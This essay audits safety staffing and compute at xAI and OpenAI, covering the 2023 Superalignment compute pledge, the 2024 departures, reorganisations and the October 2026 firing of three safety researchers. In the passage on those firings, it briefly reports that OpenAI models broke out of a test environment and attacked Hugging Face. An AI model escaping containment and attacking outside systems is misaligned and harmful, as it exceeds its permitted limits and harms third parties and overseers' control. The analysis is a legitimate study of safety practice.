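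The lawsuit also complicates the headcount. If Kim is right, a generous count that included Ba as a fraction of a staff member would be adding someone who worked against the rest of the team. It is also unclear whether to count Kim himself. According to *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of TechCrunch's reporting, the complaint says that he re-evaluated Grok's political bias and discriminatory tendencies after the Hitler episode. This is safety work in a broad sense, but he may have done it as an engineer on Grok rather than as one of the three people on the safety team.

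The Center for AI Safety, Hendrycks's organisation, named Kim as its president in the week before he sued. The organisation had lent xAI some credibility in 2023, but Kim was now accusing xAI of punishing him for caring about safety. The appointment suggests that specialists take him seriously, though it also gives him a professional stake in the subject of his lawsuit.

### Signs of rebuilding

xAI began recruiting for its safety team after the image scandal. Siddiqui and colleagues found advertisements for several safety roles and for a manager to deal with law enforcement. This does not contradict the "dead org" remark of the same month, since a company that has lost its safety team has every reason to advertise for a new one.

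However, the advertised jobs may not have involved the kind of work the old team did. The advertisement that the reporters quote was for someone to build models that detect and deal with "violative content in areas like abuse, spam, and child safety", which is mainly content moderation. xAI clearly needed more of it, but ten such hires could more than triple the number of people with "safety" in their job descriptions without adding anyone who studies how to control a system more capable than its makers.

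By mid-March 2026, nine of Musk's eleven co-founders and about a dozen senior engineers had left xAI, according to Fortune (2026). Wayt attributes the later loss of more than 50 researchers and engineers to layoffs, firings and resignations, but gives no figure for safety staff. Some of the 50 may have done embedded safety work, and a count of dedicated safety staff would not include that loss.

At least some safety work was in progress by September. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) covers a new model with safety improvements. These could have been made by a rebuilt team, two remaining specialists, or Grok engineers with other duties. By early December 2026, xAI did not appear to have named successors to Mu and Stark or said how many of the advertised posts it had filled.

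SpaceX's prospectus for its stock market listing gives a total of over 22,000 full-time employees across rockets, satellites and AI at the end of March 2026, but its short section on staff gives no separate number for xAI or its safety staff. SOC Investment Group, a shareholder group, complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the filing left out the exodus of xAI's co-founders, Bloomberg Government reports. The last safety staffing figure known to have come from xAI itself is still from mid-2025, when the company reported three safety engineers and one person in product safety.

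## Auditing OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its compute

OpenAI's best-known safety promise was a pledge of compute, which it set out in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). The company launched the Superalignment team on 5 July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. Altman had earlier talked about endowing a prize, but that spring he came to favour a team inside the company, according to a New Yorker investigation by Farrow and Marantz, quoted by Mowshowitz.

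The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human expert, check that people could trust it, and run a vast number of copies to work out how to align superintelligence. In a podcast interview that month, Filan's *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said he wanted a good idea of the necessary techniques after two years and a mostly finished automated researcher after three, which left a year to use it on the main problem. He had about 20 people and thought the team unlikely to pass 100 within the four years, since software would do most of the research. Because the team was meant to be small, compute is a better measure than headcount of how seriously OpenAI took the project.

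Leike told Filan that a fifth of OpenAI's compute was enough to show that the company was serious, but not so much that it would have to stop training state-of-the-art models. He called the pledge the largest single investment in alignment so far and thought it might exceed all the others combined. The New Yorker put the pledge's potential value at more than a billion dollars.

### The wording of the promise

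OpenAI pledged to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the following four years to aligning superintelligence. Most of the later dispute comes from what this wording does not specify.

The clearest part of the pledge is its base, the compute OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023. Compute that OpenAI bought later doesn't count. Leike told Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that the base included everything OpenAI could use at the time plus everything it had on order, so it was larger than the set of chips then running. When Filan asked whether the team would keep the same share as OpenAI acquired more compute, Leike said it depended on how things went. He was confident that the team would get more compute if it had a good plan, but he had no promise of it.

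It is less clear who would receive the compute. The announcement's opening summary mentions the new team and the 20 percent in one sentence, and says the compute is for "this effort". Further down, OpenAI dedicates the compute to the problem, calls the team its "chief basic research bet", and expects "many teams to contribute". From the start, Leike took the compute to be for the problem rather than the team. He told Wiblin that it was "not necessarily for this particular team", and that another team with more experience of running things at scale might end up using much of it.

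OpenAI gave no schedule for the pledge. In the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites a source who said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the figure. It could have meant 20 percent each year for four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of it in the fourth.

### What the percentages amount to

These schedules differ greatly once the calculation includes OpenAI's growth. Let S be the compute that OpenAI had secured in July 2023, and suppose that its whole fleet of chips starts at S and triples every July. An S-year is the work that S can do in one year. The table is illustrative and uses no internal OpenAI data. The first three percentage columns show the safety allocation as a share of the fleet at the time.

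| Year from July | Size of fleet | 20% of S every year | 5% of S a year | 1% of S for three years, then 17% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | S | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 2024 | 3S | 6.7% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| 2025 | 9S | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 2026 | 27S | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Four-year total | 40 S-years | 0.8 S-years | 0.2 S-years | 0.2 S-years |

Even the most generous schedule uses less than 1 percent of the fleet in the final year and 2 percent of the fleet's total capacity over the four years. The other two schedules each use 0.5 percent of that total. If the pledge meant a fifth of all OpenAI's compute until 2027, it would come to 8 S-years, ten times the most generous schedule and forty times each of the others.

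Belief-driven allocation concerns the share of resources that goes to safety, and OpenAI could have fully kept this promise while the promised compute's share of its fleet fell by two thirds every year. One of Wiblin's listeners asked whether OpenAI might be increasing its investment in more capable models much faster than its investment in alignment. Leike replied that the right comparison was with earlier spending on alignment, which the pledge would raise by far more than a factor of three. That is a fair defence of the pledge as a contribution to the field, but it doesn't answer the listener's question.

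Tripling each year is close to OpenAI's actual growth. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, gives the company's capacity as 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, treats these as year-end figures. Power understates the growth because newer chips do more work per watt, so Epoch AI converts it into the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same capacity on paper. Its central estimates are 384,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later, an increase of 4.5 times. A second method, based on OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, gives an increase of 3.2 times. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* puts the growth at about four times a year. At that rate, the share in the generous schedule would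 fall from 20 percent to 5, 1.3 and 0.3 percent, so the table, if anything, overstates the pledge's share of OpenAI's compute.

The size of S is harder to estimate. If all the compute on order in July 2023 was running by the end of that year, and OpenAI had added little else, S was about 0.2 gigawatts and a fifth of it was 40 megawatts. Those 40 megawatts are about 2 percent of the capacity Friar gives for 2025. But some of the orders may have been for delivery well into 2024, and S could then have been two or three times larger. OpenAI does not appear to have published the number.

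An alignment team's share could also reasonably be measured against either all of OpenAI's compute or only the part used for research and development. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) finds that in 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between developing models and running them for customers. A team with 2 percent of all compute that year would have had about 4 percent of the compute for research and development. In 2024 a larger part of the total went to research, so the two percentages would have been closer.

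### What the team reportedly received

OpenAI reviews its compute budget every quarter. Between reviews, researchers can request "flex" compute, which is extra capacity for new projects. About half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work told Kahn that the team's regular budget never came close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and that executives routinely refused its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn.

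Leike's own statements could be used to defend a low budget in the first months. He told Wiblin that none of the team's methods was ready to run at scale, and he told Filan that the team might need much less than the full amount. Kahn's account of the refusals weakens this defence. If it is accurate, the team had uses in mind for the chips it requested, and executives refused while the team was still far below its supposed allocation. The team published experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source told Kahn that the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

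The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with the board to dismiss Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. The first account suggests that the team's compute depended on Sutskever's standing in the company, and the second that OpenAI never set it aside. The pledge seems to have had little influence on the quarterly budget in either case.

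The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that, according to four people who had worked on the team or closely with it, the team received between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. Researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping the better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this. Leike complained to Murati, who reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

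Almost all of these people are anonymous, and some may have spoken to both publications, so the two reports may not have ten independent sources between them. Kahn's sources feared losing their jobs or their shares in OpenAI, which gave them a reason to stay anonymous and perhaps to resent the company. But Leike complained publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The sources could easily have been wrong by a few percentage points, but it is much harder to see how so many people close to the team could have mistaken 20 percent for 2.

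Whether 1 to 2 percent broke the promise depends on the schedule. The sources gave a share of the company's compute, while the pledge is a share of S, so 2 percent of the fleet would equal 5 percent of S only if the fleet had grown to 2.5 times S, and 1 percent would only if it had grown to 5 times S. The team existed for about ten months before OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024. A fleet that started at S and tripled smoothly over a year would have reached 2.5 times S only at the end of those ten months, and would have averaged about 1.6 times S. The team would then have had chips worth between 1.6 and 3.3 percent of S on average, less than even the 5 percent schedule required. The real shortfall was probably larger, because S included chips that had not yet arrived, so the running fleet must have started out smaller than S.

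The reported figures fall much further short of the 20 percent schedule, which they would have met only if the fleet had reached 10 to 20 times S. Of the three schedules, they satisfy only the back-loaded one, which required just 1 or 2 percent of S in the early years. OpenAI could still have intended to deliver the rest in the fourth year.

Murati's reported reply makes that intention hard to believe. An executive saving the compute for 2026 could have told Leike to wait. If she instead told him that the commitment had never been realistic, at least one of the people deciding on his requests was not working towards any of these schedules. This seems more damaging than the percentages, although it rests on a single reported conversation and other executives may have disagreed with her.

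### OpenAI's answer to the senators

Two months after Kahn's article, Brian Schatz and four other senators asked Altman in a U.S. Senate letter (2024) whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of "its computing resources" to AI safety research. They also asked what steps it was taking to do so or, if it would not, what percentage it was actually dedicating. The senators left out the words "secured to date", so they described a much larger promise than OpenAI had made.

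Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied for OpenAI on 31 July 2024. He wrote that the company had promised AI safety at least a fifth of the computing resources it "had secured", spread over several years. He said the commitment had always covered safety efforts across the company, not one specific team, and that OpenAI continued to uphold it. Because he answered yes, the senators' request for an actual percentage no longer applied. The words "had secured" limit the pledge to the compute of July 2023, but a reader who did not already know about the limit would probably miss it. NDTV reported the answer as a promise of 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources. In a post the next day, which NDTV also carried, Altman mentioned 20 percent of "the computing resources" for safety efforts "across the entire company" but did not say when OpenAI had secured them.

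One critic called the letter gaslighting, arguing that everyone, including people at OpenAI, had understood the compute to be for the Superalignment team. The critic later posted a correction, accepting that OpenAI had promised the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment rather than to the team. But the critic still argued that OpenAI had broken the spirit of the pledge by giving the team neither the compute nor a plan for when it would arrive, even if the literal text required nothing before 2027.

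The correction is right about the team, as Leike's interview with Wiblin confirms. But Kwon also changed the purpose of the compute from aligning superintelligence to AI safety in general, and the announcement doesn't support that change. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that the new team's work was "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, and on misuse, disinformation and bias. Leike told Filan that making current models follow instructions and behave well already involved more than a hundred people, perhaps hundreds, across many other teams. If those teams' compute counts toward the pledge, OpenAI may have met much of it with work it would have done anyway.

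Other teams may well have done research on aligning superintelligence, and a proper audit would include their compute. For OpenAI to have met even the 5 percent schedule during the Superalignment team's ten months, those other teams would have needed chips amounting to roughly another 1.7 to 3.4 percent of S, or between half and twice what the Superalignment team had. OpenAI could have answered its critics by naming such projects, and its later remarks don't suggest an obvious candidate. According to Tech Brew, when The New Yorker asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." The representative may just not have recognised the term. Altman told the magazine that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", which could describe much of the research at any AI company.

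### The deadline, and a promise that outsiders could check

The four years end in July 2027, and the announcement does not commit OpenAI to a particular amount before then. A critic can already say that the Superalignment team did not get a fifth of the July 2023 compute, or that OpenAI misled the people who expected it to. But nobody can judge whether OpenAI kept the literal promise until the four-year total is known.

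OpenAI could also catch up late using a small share of its chips. In early December 2026, seven months remained before the deadline. If OpenAI had used no compute on aligning superintelligence by then, and its fleet stood at 27 times S, as in the table, it could still supply all 0.2 S-years that the two smaller schedules require by setting aside about 1.3 percent of its chips until the deadline. The company could therefore neglect the problem for more than three years and still claim to have kept its word. Compute in 2027 is a poor substitute for compute in 2023 for research that was supposed to come before superintelligence, although Leike's plan did call for the most compute late on, once there was an automated researcher to run.

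OpenAI could have made the pledge checkable with a few more sentences, by publishing S or, better, by promising an absolute amount, because outsiders can't check a percentage of a secret number. The unit matters too, because newer chips do more work per megawatt. By Epoch AI's figures, 40 megawatts would run about 27,500 H100 chips, or enough of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips to do the work of about 48,000 H100s. A promise in megawatts would let a company give its safety researchers the oldest hardware, which is what the Superalignment researcher described. Promising H100-equivalent hours would prevent this, but the pledge would still need a rule about access to the newest clusters, since some experiments can't run on old ones however many hours are available.

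The pledge would also have needed a quarterly minimum, to match OpenAI's budget cycle, and a rule on whether unused compute carries over. A team that isn't ready to spend its share in the first year should be entitled to use it later. The definition of eligible work matters most. It could include research by any team on overseeing systems more capable than people, and exclude content moderation, routine product training and anything else OpenAI would need to sell ChatGPT.

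Finally, someone outside the company would have to see the usage records and publish the total each year. Leike made a similar argument about checking whether a model is aligned. He told Filan that his own team was badly placed to do this because it was part of OpenAI, and that it is easy to convince yourself of things you have an incentive to believe.

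## Counting OpenAI's safety staff after the departures

OpenAI never promised to employ a particular number of safety staff, and it does not appear to have published how many it has. Outsiders mostly know about the people who left, because resignations usually get more news coverage than new hires. A long list of departures can therefore make a team seem to have shrunk even if the company has replaced everyone who left.

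OpenAI had already rebuilt its safety staff once. According to *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025), Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, and Daniela Amodei, its vice president of safety and policy, left in 2020. Dario later co-founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors. Three years after the departures, OpenAI had enough alignment researchers to start Superalignment with about 20 people.

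### The departures of 2024

The next wave began in mid-May 2024, when Sutskever announced that he was leaving. He wrote in his farewell post that he was confident the company's artificial general intelligence would be "both safe and beneficial". Leike resigned the same week and criticized the company. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes his post of 17 May, in which he said he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities, "until we reached a breaking point". He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Bloomberg reported the same day that OpenAI had dissolved Superalignment and would fold it into its wider research.

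The team's two leaders gave opposite impressions of the company within days of each other. Leike's statement is probably more informative, because people who leave on good terms tend to write something like Sutskever's sentence whatever they think of the company. But Leike soon joined Anthropic, so he may not have been a neutral critic.

More researchers left over the summer. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, names eight: co-founder John Schulman, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Todor Markov, Jonathan Uesato and Jeffrey Wu. Schulman also went to Anthropic, but he wrote that he was not leaving because of a lack of support for alignment research.

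In the autumn OpenAI disbanded AGI Readiness, a team that advised on how prepared the company and the world were for human-level AI. Lilian Weng also stopped being head of safety systems that year, and Johannes Heidecke succeeded her.

### Kokotajlo's estimate

The best-known estimate comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until he quit in April 2024. He told Goldman in August that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety remained, which means about 14, or 47 percent, had left.

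Goldman gives no method for the estimate. Kokotajlo still had friends doing AGI safety work at the company, so he presumably relied on memory and on what he had heard since leaving. The eight people Goldman names, plus Sutskever, Leike and Kokotajlo himself, make eleven, so 14 is believable if Kokotajlo counted all of them. The figure of 30 is harder to check because it depends on whose work he regarded as AGI safety. Fourteen departures would be 35 percent of a group of 40 and 56 percent of a group of 25.

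OpenAI did not answer Fortune before publication. A spokesperson said afterward that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems," believed in its scientific approach to risk, and considered rigorous debate about the risks crucial. Goldman reports no objection to Kokotajlo's numbers and no alternative figures. That is weak support for the estimate, since companies often decline to discuss staffing, but mentioning a much larger team would have been easy and would have made OpenAI look good.

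Kokotajlo thought people were "sort of individually giving up" as OpenAI turned towards products, rather than walking out together. He said that those who focused on AGI safety were "increasingly marginalized". He couldn't speak for everybody's reasons, but he suspected that many shared his view that OpenAI was close to building AGI and not ready for it.

Goldman also reports the opposing view of researchers such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, who think talk of AI threatening humanity is overhyped. If they are right, OpenAI lost little of value when the safety staff left. But OpenAI can't consistently make that argument, because it had warned of human extinction in its own announcement a year earlier.

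### Departures and shrinkage

Kokotajlo took a group of 30 people and estimated that 16 were still there. His figure leaves out anyone who joined during 2024, whether from outside OpenAI or from another team, so it doesn't measure the team's total size.

Kokotajlo said that some people who stayed after OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. Others may have moved to different work. The number of people working on AGI safety in August 2024 could therefore have been above or below 16.

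Even so, the departures were unusually fast. If all 30 were there at the start of 2024, the group would have lost about three people in eight months at 15 percent annual turnover, and about six at 30 percent. Losing 14 suggests a cause other than ordinary job-changing, even if OpenAI filled every vacancy.

The seniority of the staff matters as well as their number. A new researcher might run equally good experiments but couldn't replace Sutskever's influence in arguments over chips. Burns, Kirchner and Wu had all worked on the team's December 2023 experiments, so OpenAI also lost much of the practical knowledge behind that research.

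The share of employees who work on safety also depends on how fast the rest of the company grows. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023. By March 2026 it had about 4,500 and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Tetley (2026), who cites a Financial Times report based on two unnamed people. The first two rows of the table are based on the assumption that OpenAI grew at a steady rate between November 2023 and March 2026, because no firm total for 2024 was available.

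| Date | Total employees | AGI safety staff, from Kokotajlo | Staff needed to keep the January 2024 share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 870 (estimate) | 30 | 30 |
| August 2024 | 1,350 (estimate) | 16, without new hires | 47 |
| March 2026 | 4,500 | Unknown | 155 |
| December 2026 | 8,000 (planned) | Unknown | 275 |

On these assumptions, the share fell by about two thirds in eight months, from 3.4 percent of employees to 1.2 percent, although the group lost less than half its members. If OpenAI had replaced all 14 people who left by August, the share would still have fallen to 2.2 percent. A team of 30 would be less than 0.4 percent of a company of 8,000.

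OpenAI may have had good reasons to let the share fall. A company that hires a thousand salespeople doesn't obviously need 34 more alignment researchers. Safety staff as a share of research staff would be a fairer measure, but OpenAI does not seem to have published the numbers needed to calculate it.

### Hiring and reorganisation

OpenAI hired safety researchers after 2024. Three of them, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, described their careers in an open letter of October 2026, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak had worked at Anthropic. Wang had once been an intern at OpenAI and returned in 2025 after leading a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive people. At OpenAI they studied whether people can still follow a model's written reasoning,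 and worked on tests for misalignment and on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

Altman explained the departures by telling The New Yorker that his "vibes don't really fit with a lot of this traditional A.I.-safety stuff", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. But OpenAI was still recruiting from the traditional safety community, since these hires came from Anthropic, Apollo and the institute.

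In February 2026, OpenAI also hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as head of preparedness, a role that involves finding out whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophic harm and how to contain them. Altman said the appointment would help him sleep better. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that researchers who worked on safeguards publicly resigned from both OpenAI and Anthropic that month. Since Anthropic has a stronger reputation for caution, resignations alone don't show that a company neglects safety.

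The leadership changed again in the summer. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Heidecke was leaving after two years in charge of safety systems. In a memo to staff, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems while OpenAI looked for a permanent one, and by August the company was calling her "our head of safety". She was the third person in the job since the start of 2024, after Weng and Heidecke.

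A few weeks later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The two accounts are closer than they sound. As Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out, neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams now had responsibility for separate subjects, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The disagreement is about whether the people doing this work still formed a team. (Constantin's original article took the Financial Times' side, and she later acknowledged that she should have asked OpenAI for comment first.)

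That disagreement could change the headcount without anyone leaving, because only people on a safety team count as dedicated safety staff. The Preparedness researchers all still count if OpenAI is right, but some may not if the Financial Times is right, even if they spend their days on the same evaluations. The spokesperson also didn't mention Scandinaro in the statement, so it isn't clear whether he still leads the work that OpenAI hired him to lead.

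At the start of December 2026, Glaese is at the top of the known structure, with Jain below her and leaders for the main catastrophic risks reporting to Jain. The number of people below them is unknown, and no figure seems to have appeared since OpenAI's vague survey answer in 2025.

Korbak and colleagues write that 394 people at OpenAI signed Pacing the Frontier, a July 2026 petition that asked the US government to support ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. That is between 5 and 9 percent of the workforce, depending on how much of its planned hiring OpenAI had done. Most of the signatories presumably don't work on safety, so the number measures concern about safety rather than investment in it. There are 13 times as many of them as there were people in the group Kokotajlo described, which suggests that OpenAI's safety teams aren't limited by a shortage of willing people.

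Even OpenAI might struggle to produce the most important figure here, the number of its people working to prevent extinction. The company representative who told The New Yorker that existential safety was "not, like, a thing" may have been expressing indifference or accurately describing the organisation. OpenAI has teams with names such as Preparedness and safety systems, and its researchers study monitoring or misalignment. Much of this is existential safety work, though it isn't labelled that way. The remark is therefore poor evidence that nobody does the work, but it suggests that OpenAI doesn't count it as a separate category.

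### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni around the start of October. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports both sides of the dispute. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details. In a public statement included in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, it said the decision followed a thorough investigation.

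The three deny acting outside their jobs. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had asked METR to audit an incident in which its models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni had been negotiating with other companies over commitments to keep models' reasoning readable, and says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

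Wang's case concerned an executive's email account, which she could read because she had helped with recruiting. She says she had asked IT to remove her access, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. Her account gives OpenAI's charge some factual basis, but an accident reported at once would be an odd reason to dismiss her. Without OpenAI's evidence, outsiders can't tell whether there was more to the case.

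OpenAI hasn't revealed whether its safety team is closer to 30 people or 300, so three dismissals could be about a tenth of the team or about a hundredth. The effect on the people who remain may matter more. Korbak and colleagues argue that their former coworkers are now afraid to speak, because conduct that seemed normal one month became a reason for dismissal the next. They have an obvious interest in saying this, but if they are right, the safety staff can do less than their headcount suggests, since much of their value lies in telling managers what they don't want to hear.

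They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR, but so far it hasn't. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. These assessors are not OpenAI employees and don't belong in its headcount, though they may do work that would otherwise require more safety staff.

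### Rosie Campbell's testimony

Rosie Campbell, who joined OpenAI in 2021 and worked on AGI Readiness, testified at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to a summary by NeuronFeed, a news aggregator, she said that OpenAI was "very research-focused" when she arrived and that people commonly talked about AGI and safety, but that it became more like a product company over time. She left in 2024 after OpenAI disbanded her team.

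Her description fits a fall in the share of staff who work on safety. When a company grows about sixfold in a little over two years, mostly by hiring people who don't work on safety, conversations will change even if no safety researcher leaves. Her testimony therefore can't show how much of the change she noticed came from departures rather than growth.

She also gave an example of safety procedures failing. Microsoft had released GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated the model. The release posed little risk, but she thought the company needed "to set strong precedents" before the technology became more powerful. Under cross-examination she accepted that building AGI takes a lot of money.

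OpenAI's lawyers then pressed Campbell to compare the company with xAI, which Musk ran. She conceded that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better. Nothing in the summary suggests that she had inside knowledge of xAI, but she had little reason to flatter OpenAI, since she was a former employee criticising it in court.

The staffing figures also support Campbell's ranking, but they don't show how far ahead OpenAI was by 2025. The 16 people in Kokotajlo's estimate were about 1.2 percent of OpenAI's employees in August 2024, whereas xAI's dedicated safety staff were at most 0.27 percent of its employees in mid-2025. The comparison favours xAI in one respect, because its figure includes product safety while Kokotajlo's leaves out people who worked only on current models. But xAI also employed many data labellers directly, which lowers its share. The figures are a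 year apart, and OpenAI's share may have fallen a long way in that time.

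## Whether embedding safety work in product teams hides or excuses thin staffing

Counts of dedicated safety staff leave out embedded safety work, which both companies have pointed to when critics asked where their safety teams had gone. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist's Exit* (2024) reports that when OpenAI dissolved Superalignment in May 2024, it said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research to help meet its safety goals. Kahn reports that about 25 people were left on the team by then, and that OpenAI told them it was reassigning them within the company. Google and Meta had already dispersed safety staff in similar ways. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) notes that all three companies argued that the work should happen throughout a company rather than in a separate team.

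In a joint post replying to Leike's criticisms, Altman and Brockman said they wanted a "very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would now put much more emphasis on testing the models it was developing than on theoretical work to make future, more powerful models safe. The researchers were therefore changing subject as well as team. The 2023 pledge had been about aligning superintelligence, so a researcher who moves to testing the next version of ChatGPT is still doing safety work, but not the work OpenAI had promised.

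After former employees said in February 2026 that safety was dead at xAI, Musk replied that "everyone's job is safety" and dismissed a dedicated safety team as "some fake department with no power to assuage the concerns of outsiders". He added that Tesla and SpaceX make the safest car and the safest rocket without a safety team.

Musk claimed more than OpenAI had. OpenAI said its specialists would continue their work in other teams, which could be true of 25 people. Musk implied that xAI needed no specialists, so his defence works only if hundreds of engineers actually do some safety work. He had a point about powerless departments, since OpenAI's executives had routinely refused Superalignment's requests for extra compute, but a company can also fix this by giving its safety department some power.

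### Safety staff at SpaceX and Tesla

SpaceX's own job advertisements contradict Musk by describing dedicated safety staff. *Lead Flight Safety Engineer (Starship)* describes a "Starship flight safety group" that makes its own hiring decisions. Its engineers simulate ways the rocket could fail, estimate the danger to the public, and write the safety analysis that federal rules require for a launch licence.

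Other SpaceX advertisements describe similar jobs. *Flight Reliability Engineer, System Safety (Starship)* gives the engineer "primary responsibility" for developing safety and reliability models. *Sr. Flight Reliability Engineer (Starship)* lists the main task as identifying, documenting and managing risk, partly from a console during major tests. *Sr. Program Reliability Engineer* mentions a "Quality and Build Reliability org" and assessments of whether rockets are fit to fly government missions. According to Fortune (2023), the company's vice president for build and flight reliability in 2023 was William Gerstenmaier, who had previously overseen spaceflight at NASA.

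Musk may have meant that SpaceX has no safety department isolated from engineering. That would be closer to the truth, because the advertisements describe reliability engineers working with the design, build and operations teams. But those engineers are specialists whose main job is safety, and embedding them is very different from relying on everyone else to remember safety.

There is less evidence on Tesla. Mowshowitz notes that the company has an environmental, health and safety team, but such teams usually protect workers, and Musk was talking about the safety of cars. The same applies to the "Environmental Health and Safety team" in SpaceX's *Process Safety Engineer* (2026). Mowshowitz also disputes that Tesla makes the safest car because three chatbots chose Mazda and a fourth chose Volvo, which is little better as evidence than Musk's assertion.

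SpaceX also needs a launch licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. ProPublica reports that two FAA safety inspectors were at SpaceX's mission control for a Starship launch that ended in an explosion. xAI needs no comparable licence to release Grok in the United States, so the safety of SpaceX's rockets is weak evidence of how xAI would do without a safety team or a regulator who could refuse a release.

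*Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes Musk's July proposal that leading developers review each other's most advanced models before release, with government as a last resort. Specific people would then have a duty to look for danger, roughly as a safety team does. That same month, xAI advertised for a *Quality Program Lead, X Safety* (2026), although the job title suggests work on the social network rather than on catastrophic risk.

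### The case for embedding

Engineers determine much of a model's behaviour months before release, when they choose its training data and decide which answers to reward. A safety researcher on the training team can change the data while that is still easy, whereas a separate team that tests the finished model can recommend releasing it, patching it or waiting. Embedded researchers may also find it easier to get chips, because they can run experiments within the company's main projects. OpenAI's Superalignment team worked outside those projects, so it had to ask for compute and reportedly got mostly old hardware.

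A separate team can also annoy the people it needs to influence. Several AI safety experts told The Information that separating Superalignment from the rest of OpenAI's research may have been a mistake from the beginning, partly because it can create an "us-versus-them dynamic".

Boeing had a version of this problem with the employees who check its aircraft designs on behalf of the FAA. Rules that protected these checkers also made ordinary engineering conversations between them and other employees harder. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, an expert panel's review that Congress had required, reports that some employees said they hesitated to discuss compliance with colleagues in the other group, and some said a heated discussion could look like interference.

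The same report describes a case where embedding worked. When Boeing was developing its 757 and 767 airliners, specialists in human factors (how people and machines work together) helped design the flight decks, working closely with pilots and engineers in the Seattle area. The panel calls the result the gold standard of its time. The specialists' influence later eroded as Boeing reorganised, decentralised and cut staff. Embedding seems to have worked while enough specialists were close together to remain a recognisable group, and to have failed once Boeing scattered them.

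### What 5 percent of an engineer's time is worth

A safety researcher embedded in a product team usually has to serve both safety and the product, under a manager whom the company judges mainly on the product. Work on aligning future systems is especially easy to postpone, because the next release doesn't depend on it. Siddiqui and colleagues report that at xAI, Musk repeatedly championed "user active seconds" in meetings, a measure of the time people spend conversing with Grok. He also told Patel that he sets deadlines he expects to miss about half the time. Engineers who are already likely to be late have little reason to start a safety test that nobody has requested.

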